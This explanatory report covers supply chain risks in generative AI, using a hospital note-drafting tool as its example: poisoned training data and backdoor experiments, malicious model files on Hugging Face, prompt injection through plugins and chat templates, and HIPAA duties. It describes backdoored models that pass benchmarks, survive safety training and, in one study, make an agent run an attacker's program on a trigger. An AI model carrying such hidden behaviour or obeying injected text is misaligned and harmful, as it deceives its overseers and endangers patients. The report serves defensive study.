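# Supply chain vulnerabilities in generative AI systems, and the protection of health data

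## What a generative AI system is built from, and where an attacker can get in

A generative AI system produces text, images or other material in answer to a request. Most systems that work with text are built around a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a vast body of writing to continue whatever text it receives. The company that sells such a system rarely makes all of it. It may take the model from one firm, most of the software from volunteers and the computing power from a cloud provider. The system's AI supply chain is all the outside data, models, software, plugins and services used to build and run it. A supply chain vulnerability is a weakness introduced by one of them.

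Attacks on software supply chains are not new, but LLM systems often depend on more outside components than traditional software does, according to public guidance from the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man. Each component is another place where something can go wrong. Some are also of a new kind. A model consists of a few billion numbers, and nobody can tell what it will do by reading them, as a programmer could with the source code of a suspicious program.

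### A note-drafting tool, part by part

Imagine a hospital tool that drafts clinical notes. After a visit, the doctor types a few lines. The tool fetches the patient's medication list and earlier notes, and an LLM writes a draft, which the doctor corrects and files in the record. A small company, the vendor, assembled the tool and sells it to several hospitals.

| Part | What it does in the tool | Who supplies it | Whom a corrupted version reaches |
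|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Text from which the model learned | Authors of web pages and public datasets; the vendor, with sample notes | Everyone who uses a model trained on it |
| Model file | Holds the trained model | An AI company, through a model hub such as Hugging Face | Everyone who downloads it or a model derived from it |
| Adapter | Adds weights that suit the model to clinical notes | A research group, through the same hub | Every product that loads it |
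| Software packages | Load the model, pass requests to it, display the draft | Volunteers and companies, through public registries | Every program that installs that release |
| Plugin | Fetches the medication list, files the note | An outside developer, or the vendor itself | Every hospital that has switched it on |
| Hosting | Runs the model, keeps logs | A cloud provider or AI company | All customers of the affected service |
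| Patient record | Supplies the facts, receives the note | The hospital and its records company | The hospital's patients |

An attacker who gets control of one of these parts may want to run malicious code on the vendor's or the hospital's computers, change the model's behaviour, or steal data. Changing the model's behaviour can make its drafts wrong without running malicious code, for instance by omitting an allergy whenever a certain drug comes up. The stolen data may be hospital records or the credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) that give access to them. These aims often overlap, since code running inside the tool can usually steal whatever the tool can read. A model with altered behaviour only produces text, so it needs a plugin or some other channel to send data out.

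An attacker can poison the training data without any access to the vendor. Developers gather much of their text from the web, where anyone can publish a page. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material there so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. One possible result is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) explains that checking is hard because a model with a backdoor can pass standard tests and there is far too much training text for people to read through. The next section covers experiments on how much poisoned text an attacker needs. Training data can also leak. If the vendor tuned the model on real clinical notes, a user who asks in the right way may get rare passages back word for word.

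The model file holds the weights, the numbers that training produced, and an attacker can edit them directly. OWASP, an open community of security specialists, cites PoisonGPT in *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, an entry in its ranked list of risks. This model had altered parameters, spread misinformation and got past Hugging Face's safety features. Some file formats can also carry code that runs as soon as a program loads the file. This gives the attacker control of the computer, which may be the target rather than the model.

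An adapter changes a model without replacing it. A popular method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a large table of weights *W* as it is and adds the product of two thin tables, *B* and *A*, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* measures 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* is 4,096 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 4,096, the adapter has 65,536. Such small files are easy to share. They also suit attackers because, as Natanzi and Tang note, a malicious adapter can change what the model does while the base weights stay untouched. Checking only the base model's file would miss this change, as well as any tampering with the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into pieces before the model processes it.

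The vendor's developers download software packages from a registry such as PyPI, the Python registry, and each package may bring in others. Packages typically run with the same rights as the tool, so malicious code in any of them can read the notes that pass through the tool and the credentials it holds. OWASP mentions model developers who downloaded a compromised component of PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building models. The malicious LiteLLM releases of 2026 are a newer case.

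Plugins let the model read data or take actions in another system. They include connectors, tools, skills and MCP servers, the last of which follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI applications to plugins. Soon after ChatGPT began to offer plugins, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner warned in *LLM Platform Security* that arbitrary third parties develop them and that nobody should trust them implicitly. The hospital's plugin holds a credential for the patient record. If the plugin is malicious, it can inherit whatever access the assistant has, according to *Malicious plugins, tools, and platforms* from the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man. It can also attack through the text it returns, which the LLM reads. If the LLM follows that text as an instruction, the attack is a prompt injection.

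The hosting provider runs the model, so every prompt reaches its machines, including any patient details. An intruder there, or an employee who abuses their access, could read the logs. OWASP also lists LeftoverLocals, an attack that recovers LLM responses from data left in the memory of graphics chips. In another OWASP scenario, which involves no attacker, a model's operator changes its terms to allow training on customers' data unless they opt out, and the model ends up memorising sensitive details.

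The patient record belongs to the hospital, but much of its text comes from elsewhere, in referral letters, scanned documents and messages from patients. Someone who can insert a sentence into one of these can reach the model without going through a supplier. Natanzi and Tang call this person an external-content adversary. The tool both reads from and writes to the record, so a wrong dose that the doctor misses becomes source material for the next draft.

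### Malicious parts and honest parts with flaws

Some attackers build a harmful component themselves, such as a plugin that copies each clinical note to their own server, or take over a legitimate supplier's account and publish under that name. Others exploit a mistake made by the supplier. For example, a plugin might open patient records through an account with unrestricted access, without checking which doctor is making the request. It may work for years without harm until someone requests a record they shouldn't see.

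The remedy for an accidental flaw in a package can conflict with the remedy for a hijacked package. Updating to the newest version fixes a known flaw, but if someone has hijacked the package, the newest version is the dangerous one, and companies that update automatically get it first. Scanners that compare version numbers with a database of known flaws are good at finding accidental flaws but do little against a malicious release that nobody has reported yet.

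### How OWASP sorts the risks

OWASP's lists provide the usual terms for these vulnerabilities, though the numbering changes between editions. The first list, from 2023, placed supply chain vulnerabilities fifth, as *LLM05*. That entry covered outdated packages, vulnerable or abandoned models, poisoned public data, unclear terms from model operators, and third-party plugins. In one of its scenarios, an attacker supplies a flight-search plugin that generates fake links and leads users into scams.

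OWASP covered insecure plugin design in a separate entry, *LLM07*, meant for people who write plugins. It listed common faults, such as accepting raw database commands or treating everything the model passes along as a request from the user. The two entries therefore separate using a plugin from writing one, which is slightly different from separating malice from error. If a hospital installs a carelessly written plugin, LLM05 applies to the hospital and LLM07 to the plugin's developer.

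The 2025 list moved supply chain up to LLM03 and gave new attention to adapters, merged models and models that run on users' own devices. It dropped Insecure Plugin Design as an entry. *Strengthening LLM Security*, a commentary by the security company Pillar Security, traces parts of that entry to OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, which calls plugins extensions. Excessive Agency covers extensions that have unnecessary functions, permissions beyond their task, or freedom to take serious actions without confirmation. In one example, which could occur in a hospital, an extension that should read only the current user's documents logs in with a privileged account that can open everyone's. The 2025 list gives much less space to advice on how a plugin should check its inputs, which had been the core of the earlier LLM07.

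The list that OWASP (2026) published in August ranks excessive agency third and supply chain fourth. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vendor's summary, a vote among practitioners counted for three quarters of the ranking, and a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, counted for the rest. Supply chain fell one place only because excessive agency rose from sixth to third, so the change is weak evidence that supply chain attacks have become less of a problem. The supply chain entry still covers outside models, training data and adapters, as SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports. A separate OWASP list for AI agents classes plugins and MCP servers as agentic supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04), according to Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*.

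### Where researchers have found flaws, and how far a flaw spreads

The OWASP rankings rest largely on judgement, whereas Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, counted reported vulnerabilities. They searched GitHub, where developers share much of the world's open-source code, for LLM software with more than 1,000 stars, more than 30 reported issues and an update within the past year. After excluding tutorials and similar material, they had 567 repositories. They then gathered more than 4,100 vulnerability reports from public databases, a bug bounty site and security companies. They kept those from 2023 and 2024 that concerned LLM software and removed duplicates, which left 597 to read and label by hand. The final sample held 529 vulnerabilities in 75 projects, reported between January 2023 and October 2024.

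About half of them (266, or 50.3%) were in the application layer. Of those, 210 were in front ends and finished applications, which users interact with directly, and only four were in plugins and external tools. The model layer had 226 (42.7%). "Model" here means the software for training, serving and monitoring models, and has little to do with the weights. The largest group in this layer, 124, was in logging and operations tools. The data layer had 37 (7.0%).

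These shares depend a good deal on where people looked. A single bounty site, huntr, supplied 397 of the 597 reports, and four projects account for 178 of the final 529, about a third. The low figure for plugins is not reassuring, because the sample closed in October 2024, the month before Anthropic released MCP. The study also covers accidental flaws in legitimate software, so its count would not normally include a poisoned dataset or a plugin written to steal data.

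The study is more persuasive about the kinds of mistakes involved, most of which are old. The most common type, with 130 cases, was path traversal, in which a crafted file name tricks a program into reading or writing outside its own folder. Only 28 cases arose because software used the model's output without adequate checks. One flaw in Lunary, a tool for monitoring LLM applications, let people removed from an organisation keep reading and editing its prompt templates with their old tokens. A tool that logs a hospital's prompts also stores any patient data in them, which the hospital might overlook. Wang and colleagues found fixes for 300 of the 529 vulnerabilities, and 8% of those fixes did not work.

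*Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) traced the packages, models and datasets behind 3,859 applications collected from Hugging Face. Of these applications, 49% relied on at least one package with a known vulnerability, and fixed versions already existed for 70% of that group. Packages depend on other packages, most often in chains seven deep and at most fifteen, so the vendor of the note-drafting tool could choose ten packages carefully and still run code from people it has never heard of.

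Models have similar family trees, because developers take an existing model and train it further. Ma and colleagues traced 98,436 of the 109,211 models in their data, or 90.1%, back to 161 roots. This probably overstates how concentrated the hub as a whole is, and so how many models an attacker could reach by corrupting one root, because the researchers began with models that applications already used and followed the links outward, which favours large families. Flaws also pass less reliably between models than through software dependencies. Every program that installs a flawed package gets an exact copy of the flaw, while further training may weaken a backdoor or leave it intact.

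The 49% figure also needs care, because an application that includes a flawed package may never call the flawed function. Nearly two thirds of the applications had 50 likes or fewer, so many must be demonstrations or hobby projects, and a hospital supplier ought to do better. There is very little information about training data. Among 2,406 datasets, the researchers could establish only 68 links from one dataset to another, mostly because documentation was lacking. A vendor would often have no way to find out whether any of the data behind its model came from a poisoned dataset.

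### Encryption, hashes and signatures

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Encryption at rest applies this to stored data, such as databases, disks and backups, so a thief who steals an encrypted disk without the key can't read its contents. But the note-drafting tool has to read the record, so the system decrypts the data for it, and a malicious package inside the tool can then read the same decrypted text.

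Encryption in transit protects data as it crosses a network, usually with the TLS protocol, which also secures ordinary websites. TLS lets the tool check that it is connected to the right server and stops anyone along the route from reading the messages or altering them unnoticed. The protection ends at the server, so if a careless host or a dishonest plugin developer runs that server, they still receive the patient's details.

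A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The common method SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing a single weight in a model of many gigabytes produces a completely different hash. The vendor can record the hash of the model it tested and refuse to load any file that doesn't match. This catches only changes made after the test, so a file that was already malicious will still pass. An attacker who controls the download page can also replace both the file and its published hash.

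A digital signature links a file's fingerprint to a person or an organisation. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the private key approved this exact file. OWASP recommends signing and hashing model files because there is little other assurance of where a published model came from. A file with a valid signature can still be unsafe if the publisher is dishonest or incompetent, or if someone has stolen the key.

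### Patient data and the suppliers who handle it

Most of the health cases below fall under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, which covers protected health information (PHI). *§ 160.103 Definitions*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), defines PHI as health information that identifies a person, or could reasonably be used to identify one, and that a health care provider, insurer, employer or claims clearinghouse has created or received. It can be in any medium and may concern the person's past, present or future condition, care or payments. The definition has a few exceptions, such as employment records that a hospital keeps as an employer. The doctor's draft note is PHI, but the same diagnosis typed by a patient into a general chatbot at home usually isn't, because the chatbot company isn't acting for any of those organizations.

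A business associate is a supplier that handles PHI on behalf of a provider or insurer. *Business Associates*, guidance from the US health department (HHS), gives the example of an independent transcriptionist who types up a physician's dictation, which is close to what the note-drafting tool does. The vendor would therefore be a business associate, and so would a cloud company that stores the notes for the vendor, since the definition includes subcontractors. It excludes mere conduits, such as the postal service. The hospital must get written assurance, normally a contract, that its business associate will safeguard the information. A later section covers whether those safeguards must include encryption.

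The definition of a business associate requires handling PHI for someone else, and many people in an AI supply chain never do. A volunteer who maintains a Python package does not receive patient data or work for a hospital, so the volunteer is not a business associate and does not sign a business associate contract, even though the package can read the notes when it runs inside the tool.

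## Poisoned training data: two experiments

The vendor of the note-drafting tool usually cannot find out who wrote the text its model was trained on. Two experiments published in 2025 measured how much training text an attacker would need to control, one for planting false medical claims and the other for planting a backdoor.

### False medical claims in the Pile

In the medical experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, one of the most popular public collections of text for training LLMs. Developers measure training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The researchers replaced a small share of the Pile's tokens with misinformation and examined what models trained on the altered text wrote about medicine.

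An AI model wrote the false articles. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the researchers work, gives the example of a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. The team also showed how someone could hide such an article in a web page's code, where visitors would never see it but an automated crawler could still collect it. An attacker who knew the crawler's schedule could put the page up just before it was collected. TechSpot quotes the researchers' estimate that a similar attack on Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters (weights) and 2 trillion tokens of training text, would take 40,000 articles, which would cost less than $100 to write.

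The researchers kept lowering the share of false text to see where the harm would stop, but it persisted even at 0.001%. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the answers at that level contained incorrect information. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a 4.8% increase in harmful completions when the researchers used adversarial prompts, which try to provoke bad answers. The increase is the better measure of the poisoning's effect, because some of the 7% would probably have been wrong anyway. If it means percentage points, the poisoning made about one extra answer in twenty harmful, or far fewer if it is a relative increase. Either way the effect was small, but a widely used model would still repeat the false claims to many people. The attack also needs no trigger, so anyone who asks about the topic may get a harmful answer.

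The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on the open benchmarks that developers use to compare medical LLMs, so these tests did not reveal the poisoning. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* that early medical benchmarks such as MedQA and PubMedQA consist of closed, exam-style questions that mainly test recall. A model can give dangerous advice on a few topics and still score well on an exam with few questions about them. Goh and colleagues expect newer tests, which ask for longer clinical reasoning, to expose more of the damage. That seems plausible, but they report no experiment in which such a test detected a poisoned model.

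Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's answers instead. Their filter compares the answers in near real time with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores medical facts as links between items, such as a drug and the disease it treats. In a simulation it caught 91.9% of the harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *R* is the share of harmful content caught and *P* is the share of alarms that were correct. This puts *P* at about 80%, so roughly one alarm in five was false. Harmful answers should be rarer in a hospital than in a test built around them, so false alarms would make up a larger share of alarms there. The filter also checks only general medical facts and has no data about the patient, so it would not flag a draft note that leaves out an allergy.

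### A backdoor from 250 documents

The second experiment was much larger, but the planted behaviour was mild. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports work by researchers mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard runs used 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the smallest models trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. For the two smaller sizes, the researchers also tried half and double the standard amount.

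The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger `<SUDO>`, then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

To measure success, the researchers gave the models 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the text they generated next. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. At a perplexity of 50, each token is about as hard to guess as one drawn from 50 equally likely options. An increase of more than 50 meant visibly damaged text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

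The researchers found the same pattern with another behaviour. They took a half-trained public model, Pythia 6.9B, and continued its training with documents that switched from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had trained on.

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, is closer to what a hospital supplier would do itself. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the result. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples raised the success rate above 80%, with 1,000 to 100,000 examples in total. The number of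 poisoned examples needed did depend on the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights. Changing the learning rate alone moved that number from 20 to 90.

The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor during fine-tuning varied widely in 2026 experiments, so a supplier shouldn't treat any single number as a safe limit. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a reliable backdoor from 15 poisoned examples in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 23 in a 1.5-billion-parameter one, so the larger model was easier to poison. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran 161 fine-tuning experiments with a backdoor that uploads the user's credentials. They found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training data, and that no attack worked with fewer than 750.

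The 250-document result has limits. In its account of the study, Anthropic calls the behaviour low-stakes and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. The researchers also measured the gibberish backdoor straight after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, whereas a commercial model goes through several more stages before anyone uses it.

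### A fixed number and a fixed fraction

Alber and colleagues measured the poison as a share of the training text, and Souly and colleagues measured it as a number of documents. Converting both to tokens makes them comparable. In the Llama 2 estimate, 0.001% of 2 trillion tokens is 20 million tokens, so each of the 40,000 articles would be about 500 tokens long. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens.

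| Size of training set | 0.001% of it | As 500-token articles | 250 poisoned documents as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | 120,000 tokens | 240 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | 2.6 million tokens | 5,200 | 0.00016% |
| 2 trillion tokens (Llama 2) | 20 million tokens | 40,000 | 0.00002% |
| 20 trillion tokens (hypothetical) | 200 million tokens | 400,000 | 0.000002% |

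In a training set of 42 billion tokens, 0.001% is as much text as the 250 documents. It is less in a smaller set and more in a larger one. At the size of Llama 2's training set, it is almost 50 times as much.

If an attack needs a fixed fraction of the training text, a developer who doubles that text also doubles the amount of poisoned text the attacker must plant. Extra text gives no protection if the attack needs only a fixed number of documents, and it may even help the attacker, because a developer who collects more of the web is more likely to pick up the planted pages. Cost is a minor obstacle in either case, since even 400,000 articles would cost less than $1,000 at the researchers' price. Getting them all into the training set is much harder. Anthropic similarly says that access to the data was already the attacker's main obstacle, and that someone sure of getting one poisoned page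 in could always have made that page longer.

The 250-document result does not establish that the same number could plant a false medical belief. A made-up trigger word occurs almost nowhere else in the training text, so nothing contradicts what the model learns about it, whereas a false claim about a common operation is contradicted by every accurate page on the subject. A larger training set usually contains more of those pages, so the amount of misinformation needed may well grow with the training set, as the Llama 2 estimate assumes, though neither experiment tested this directly.

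### How planted text gets into a training set

All the researchers described so far poisoned the data themselves. A real attacker would have to work from outside, and there are several ways to do it through the open web.

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and many training sets include it. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining dataset. That is 270 times the smallest poisoned share in the medical experiment. A false edit only has to last until a dataset's makers copy the site, even if volunteers remove it later.

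Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the content separately. If the owner of a listed site lets the domain expire, someone else can buy it and control what later developers download. Checking each download against a hash recorded when the list was made would expose the change, but it would also reject pages that their owners had legitimately updated.

An attacker can also upload a poisoned dataset to a hub under a plausible name and wait for others to mix it into their own. Given the poor documentation that Ma and colleagues found, it could spread without a visible record.

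Fine-tuning data often comes from contractors or the organisation's own records, and the danger is that an insider could poison it. Souly and colleagues say a malicious person could join a contractor's staff, but note that researchers have studied this route less. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, by Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, lists hospital staff whose ordinary jobs let them add data, including radiology technicians, records staff and research coordinators. None of them would need access to the model or the computers that train it.

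One of their scenarios closely fits the note-drafting tool. A group of people books medical visits and recites scripted histories, an AI scribe writes these into the record, and later models train on the record. Abtahi and colleagues put the cost at $50,000 to $200,000, rate their confidence as low and know of no precedent. They estimate that detecting a poisoning campaign commonly takes 6 to 12 months. Privacy law could make this kind of campaign harder to spot, since it restricts the comparisons across patients and hospitals that might reveal a pattern. All eight of their scenarios are projections rather than documented incidents, so the case for worrying about poisoned clinical models rests on laboratory results.

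### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Before releasing a pretrained model, AI companies fine-tune it on good answers, train it to prefer some answers over others, and often reward it for completing tasks correctly. An obvious objection to both experiments is that this extra training might remove the effects of the poisoned data.

Some of Souly and colleagues' own results support the objection. When they continued pretraining on clean text, the German backdoor slowly weakened. They then imitated safety training with questions in German and answers in English. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and almost to zero in Pythia. But these examples taught nearly the opposite of the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what that behaviour is can't write examples that target it so closely.

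Earlier research is mixed on whether backdoors survive later training. Zhang and colleagues, as described by Souly and colleagues, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data. A backdoor that made the model produce gibberish survived two later stages of training, while one that switched off the model's refusals mostly did not. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues, at Anthropic, built backdoors into models and found that they survived safety training. Goh and colleagues cite that result when they warn hospitals that safety fine-tuning does not guarantee that a compromised open model is safe. Because Hubinger's team inserted the backdoors by fine-tuning, their result is strong evidence that an attacker who trains the model can make a backdoor last, but weaker evidence that an outsider could do so just by publishing web pages.

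Hu, Hu and colleagues tested the outsider's version in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, with poison making up 0.1% of the text. They then put each model through a full sequence of later training on clean data to produce an agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's server when the agent met the trigger, which is far more dangerous than producing gibberish.

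The trigger that worked best was an ordinary file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user might type without any help from the attacker. After all the training, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests. On a single attempt, the rate was 50.9%. The 32-attempt rate was already 92.0% after the first of the three later training stages, so the last two hardly changed it. The trigger also worked with file paths absent from the poisoned documents. A clinical version might use the name of a drug, though nobody in these studies has tried that.

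The success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. A rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it, reached only 10.5% in the largest model. The researchers suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. Three sizes up to 4 billion parameters are limited evidence about models many times larger, but the trend gives no reason to expect that size will protect them.

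This experiment differs most from the 250-document result in the amount of poison used. Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents, and the backdoor failed in every run. The comparison is a little unfair because their documents averaged only about 200 tokens, for a total of about 50,000. Their runs with 2,500 documents, or 500,000 tokens, are closer to the 420,000 tokens that Souly and colleagues used. In those runs, the rare-symbol trigger worked on 1.4% of requests in the 4-billion-parameter model, even with 32 attempts at each request. The 92.7% result took roughly 500,000 documents.

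Results at the lower doses also varied considerably, and the researchers trained only one model at each dose. For example, 50,000 documents gave 20.8% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model but 0.8% in the larger model, which was trained on more clean text. Random variation could explain much of that gap, but the results leave open whether a fixed number of documents is enough for a complicated behaviour.

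So later training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, but a dangerous backdoor seems to need far more than 250 documents to survive it, at least in small models. Hu and colleagues also assumed that all the later training data was clean. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) drops that assumption and describes how attackers could poison successive stages, from the example answers to the data on people's preferences.

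### Filtering and records of origin

AI companies also filter their training text, removing spam, duplicates and low-quality pages. The experiments provide little evidence of how well this filtering works against poisoned documents, because the researchers added them directly to the data. Hu and colleagues, for instance, inserted theirs into FineWeb, a collection of web text that its makers had already cleaned. But they cite a 2026 study in which Graf and colleagues found that planted content can get into realistic web-crawling pipelines.

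A filter forces the attacker to plant more poisoned documents. Suppose 250 must survive and the filter is equally likely to remove each one. The attacker must then plant about 2,500 documents if the filter catches 90% of them, or about 25,000 if it catches 99%. This is an obstacle, but 2,500 is still a modest number for an attacker who can write them with an AI model. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to catch nearly all poisoned documents.

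The kind of text also matters. The documents in the 250-document study contained several hundred random tokens in a row, which an ordinary quality filter has a fair chance of catching, while the false medical articles read like other articles. Hu and colleagues compared poison that imitated chat transcripts with poison that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a routine note about a software change. After all the training, the prose version succeeded on 92.7% of requests in the largest model and the transcripts on 3.2%, so the poison that is harder to filter was also much more effective. Searching the training text for the trigger may not help either, since Hu and colleagues cite research in which the trigger never appeared there explicitly.

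*Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes rewriting training text as a defence. A rewrite would probably drop a meaningless trigger or a run of random tokens, but it might not remove a well-written false claim, because a faithful rewrite keeps the meaning.

Testing the finished model can miss poisoning, as the medical benchmarks did. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean model. Abtahi and colleagues suggest running several models side by side, including older versions and products from other vendors, and having clinicians review the cases where they disagree. They have not validated this approach, and it could miss poisoning if all the models were trained on the same poisoned public web pages.

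Provenance is a record of where the data came from and what people did to it. Unlike a filter, it doesn't depend on recognising bad text. Goh and colleagues want developers to document their sources, curation and quality filters, and hospital security staff to check that documentation before a model goes into use. They also favour datasets with more human-moderated content. That should help, but the 6.5% estimate was for Wikipedia, which is human-moderated.

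Records of origin are most practical for fine-tuning data, which is small enough to track. Goh and colleagues recommend that if the vendor tunes its model on clinical notes, it record which hospital systems the notes came from and which periods they cover. If one source later turns out to be corrupt, the vendor can find the affected notes and retrain without them. For the pretraining data behind a downloaded model, the vendor depends on what the model's developer has disclosed.

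Hu and colleagues therefore recommend also controlling what the finished system can do, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions first. That would stop a poisoned agent from running an attacker's program, but the doctor would still have to catch any false statement that a poisoned model writes into a draft note.

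## Malicious model files on Hugging Face

Publishing a malicious model is quicker than poisoning web pages, because the attacker doesn't have to wait for a developer to collect the pages, train a model and release it. Anyone can open an account on Hugging Face and upload files under a name that resembles a well-known model's. If the vendor of the note-drafting tool downloads a malicious file, the attacker may gain control of a computer that holds credentials for several hospitals' systems.

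### How loading a model can run code

Model weights are only numbers, and copying them into memory is harmless. The risk can come from the other files that a model download usually contains, or from file formats that store the weights unsafely.

The oldest problem is pickle, Python's built-in method for saving objects to a file. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and an instruction can call almost any function that Python can find. An attacker can therefore write a file that runs system commands as soon as someone loads the model. PyTorch used pickle for its model files for years, and heise's *Hugging Face* notes that Hugging Face's documentation warns of the risk. Rapid7 found attackers using pickle-based models on Hugging Face to install remote access trojans, programs that let someone control a computer from a distance.

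*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository (the folder of files behind one model's page on the hub) that was uploaded in March 2026 and presented as the language model Qwen2. It contained a 10.2 KB pickle file instead of a model. The file connected to a server in Singapore and let the attacker type commands. Even a small language model takes up hundreds of megabytes, so the file size was a warning sign, but the repository was still downloaded 108 times in three days.

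PyTorch 2.6 and later block malicious pickle files by default, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). They do this by allowing only a restricted set of functions during loading. Older installations remain vulnerable, as do developers who turn the setting off to get an old model working.

The second route is code that the user agrees to trust. When Transformers, Hugging Face's standard loading library, doesn't yet support a model's design, the publisher adds Python files to the repository, and a configuration file points the library to them. Transformers runs this code only if the user turns on `trust_remote_code`. An attacker's code then runs with the user's permissions, before the library has read any weights. The attack doesn't depend on a bug, and developers can easily get into the habit of turning the option on because some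 legitimate models need it.

A third route is the chat template, a small program that turns the messages in a conversation into one long text, with markers showing where each begins, before the model receives them. The template often comes inside a GGUF file, a format for running models on ordinary computers. Pillar Security says the format is appealing because one file holds everything needed to run the model and the compressed weights can take 50–75% less space.

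An attacker can write a template that tries to break out of the template engine and run commands on the computer. A project listed by Ecosyste.ms checked public GGUF files for such templates. It explains that the danger arises when software runs the template outside a sandbox, a restricted environment that cannot reach the rest of the computer. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) explains that the C++ programs commonly used for GGUF files have a restricted engine without Python behind it. Transformers has a sandbox, but ThreatRoundup warns that some servers use the plain template engine without one.

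A chat template can also do harm without escaping its sandbox. It can add text to the conversation that the model follows as instructions, while the chat window shows only what the user typed. This is in effect a prompt injection that comes with the model, and a sandbox does not prevent it because chat templates are meant to add text. Pillar Security reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, a program for running models locally, in June 2025. According to TechIntelPro, both replied that they did not class it as a direct vulnerability and that users should vet the models they download.

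Attackers can also exploit bugs in the loading software. In June 2026, *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reported one that let malicious models run code.

The safetensors format avoids the pickle problem because its files contain no instructions for the computer to carry out. Each file has a short header, which lists the name, shape and position of each tensor (a table of weights), followed by the numbers themselves. Düzgün adds that the loader rejects any file whose declared tensors don't fill it exactly, so an attacker can't attach a program to the end.

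Safetensors protects only the weights file. The same repository can still contain Python code for `trust_remote_code`, and the chat template is in a separate file. The weights may also carry a backdoor, since the format doesn't restrict their values. Düzgün recounts that in 2021 a project called EvilModel hid malware in the least significant bits of a model's weights. Such a file could pass as valid safetensors, though another program would have to extract and run the malware.

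### Five malicious models among 3.27 million

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, whose open-source security project is malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of these were GGUF repositories, which held 2.56 petabytes of weights. Düzgün found five malicious repositories, all containing GGUF files, from two accounts. By the next day, the five repositories had 2,428 downloads.

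An account named Mir2k had published two of the five. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the account created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and were named after models that people expected to be released soon. The other two offered "uncensored" versions of existing models, and each model file ended with an 11.47 MB Windows trojan called ollie.

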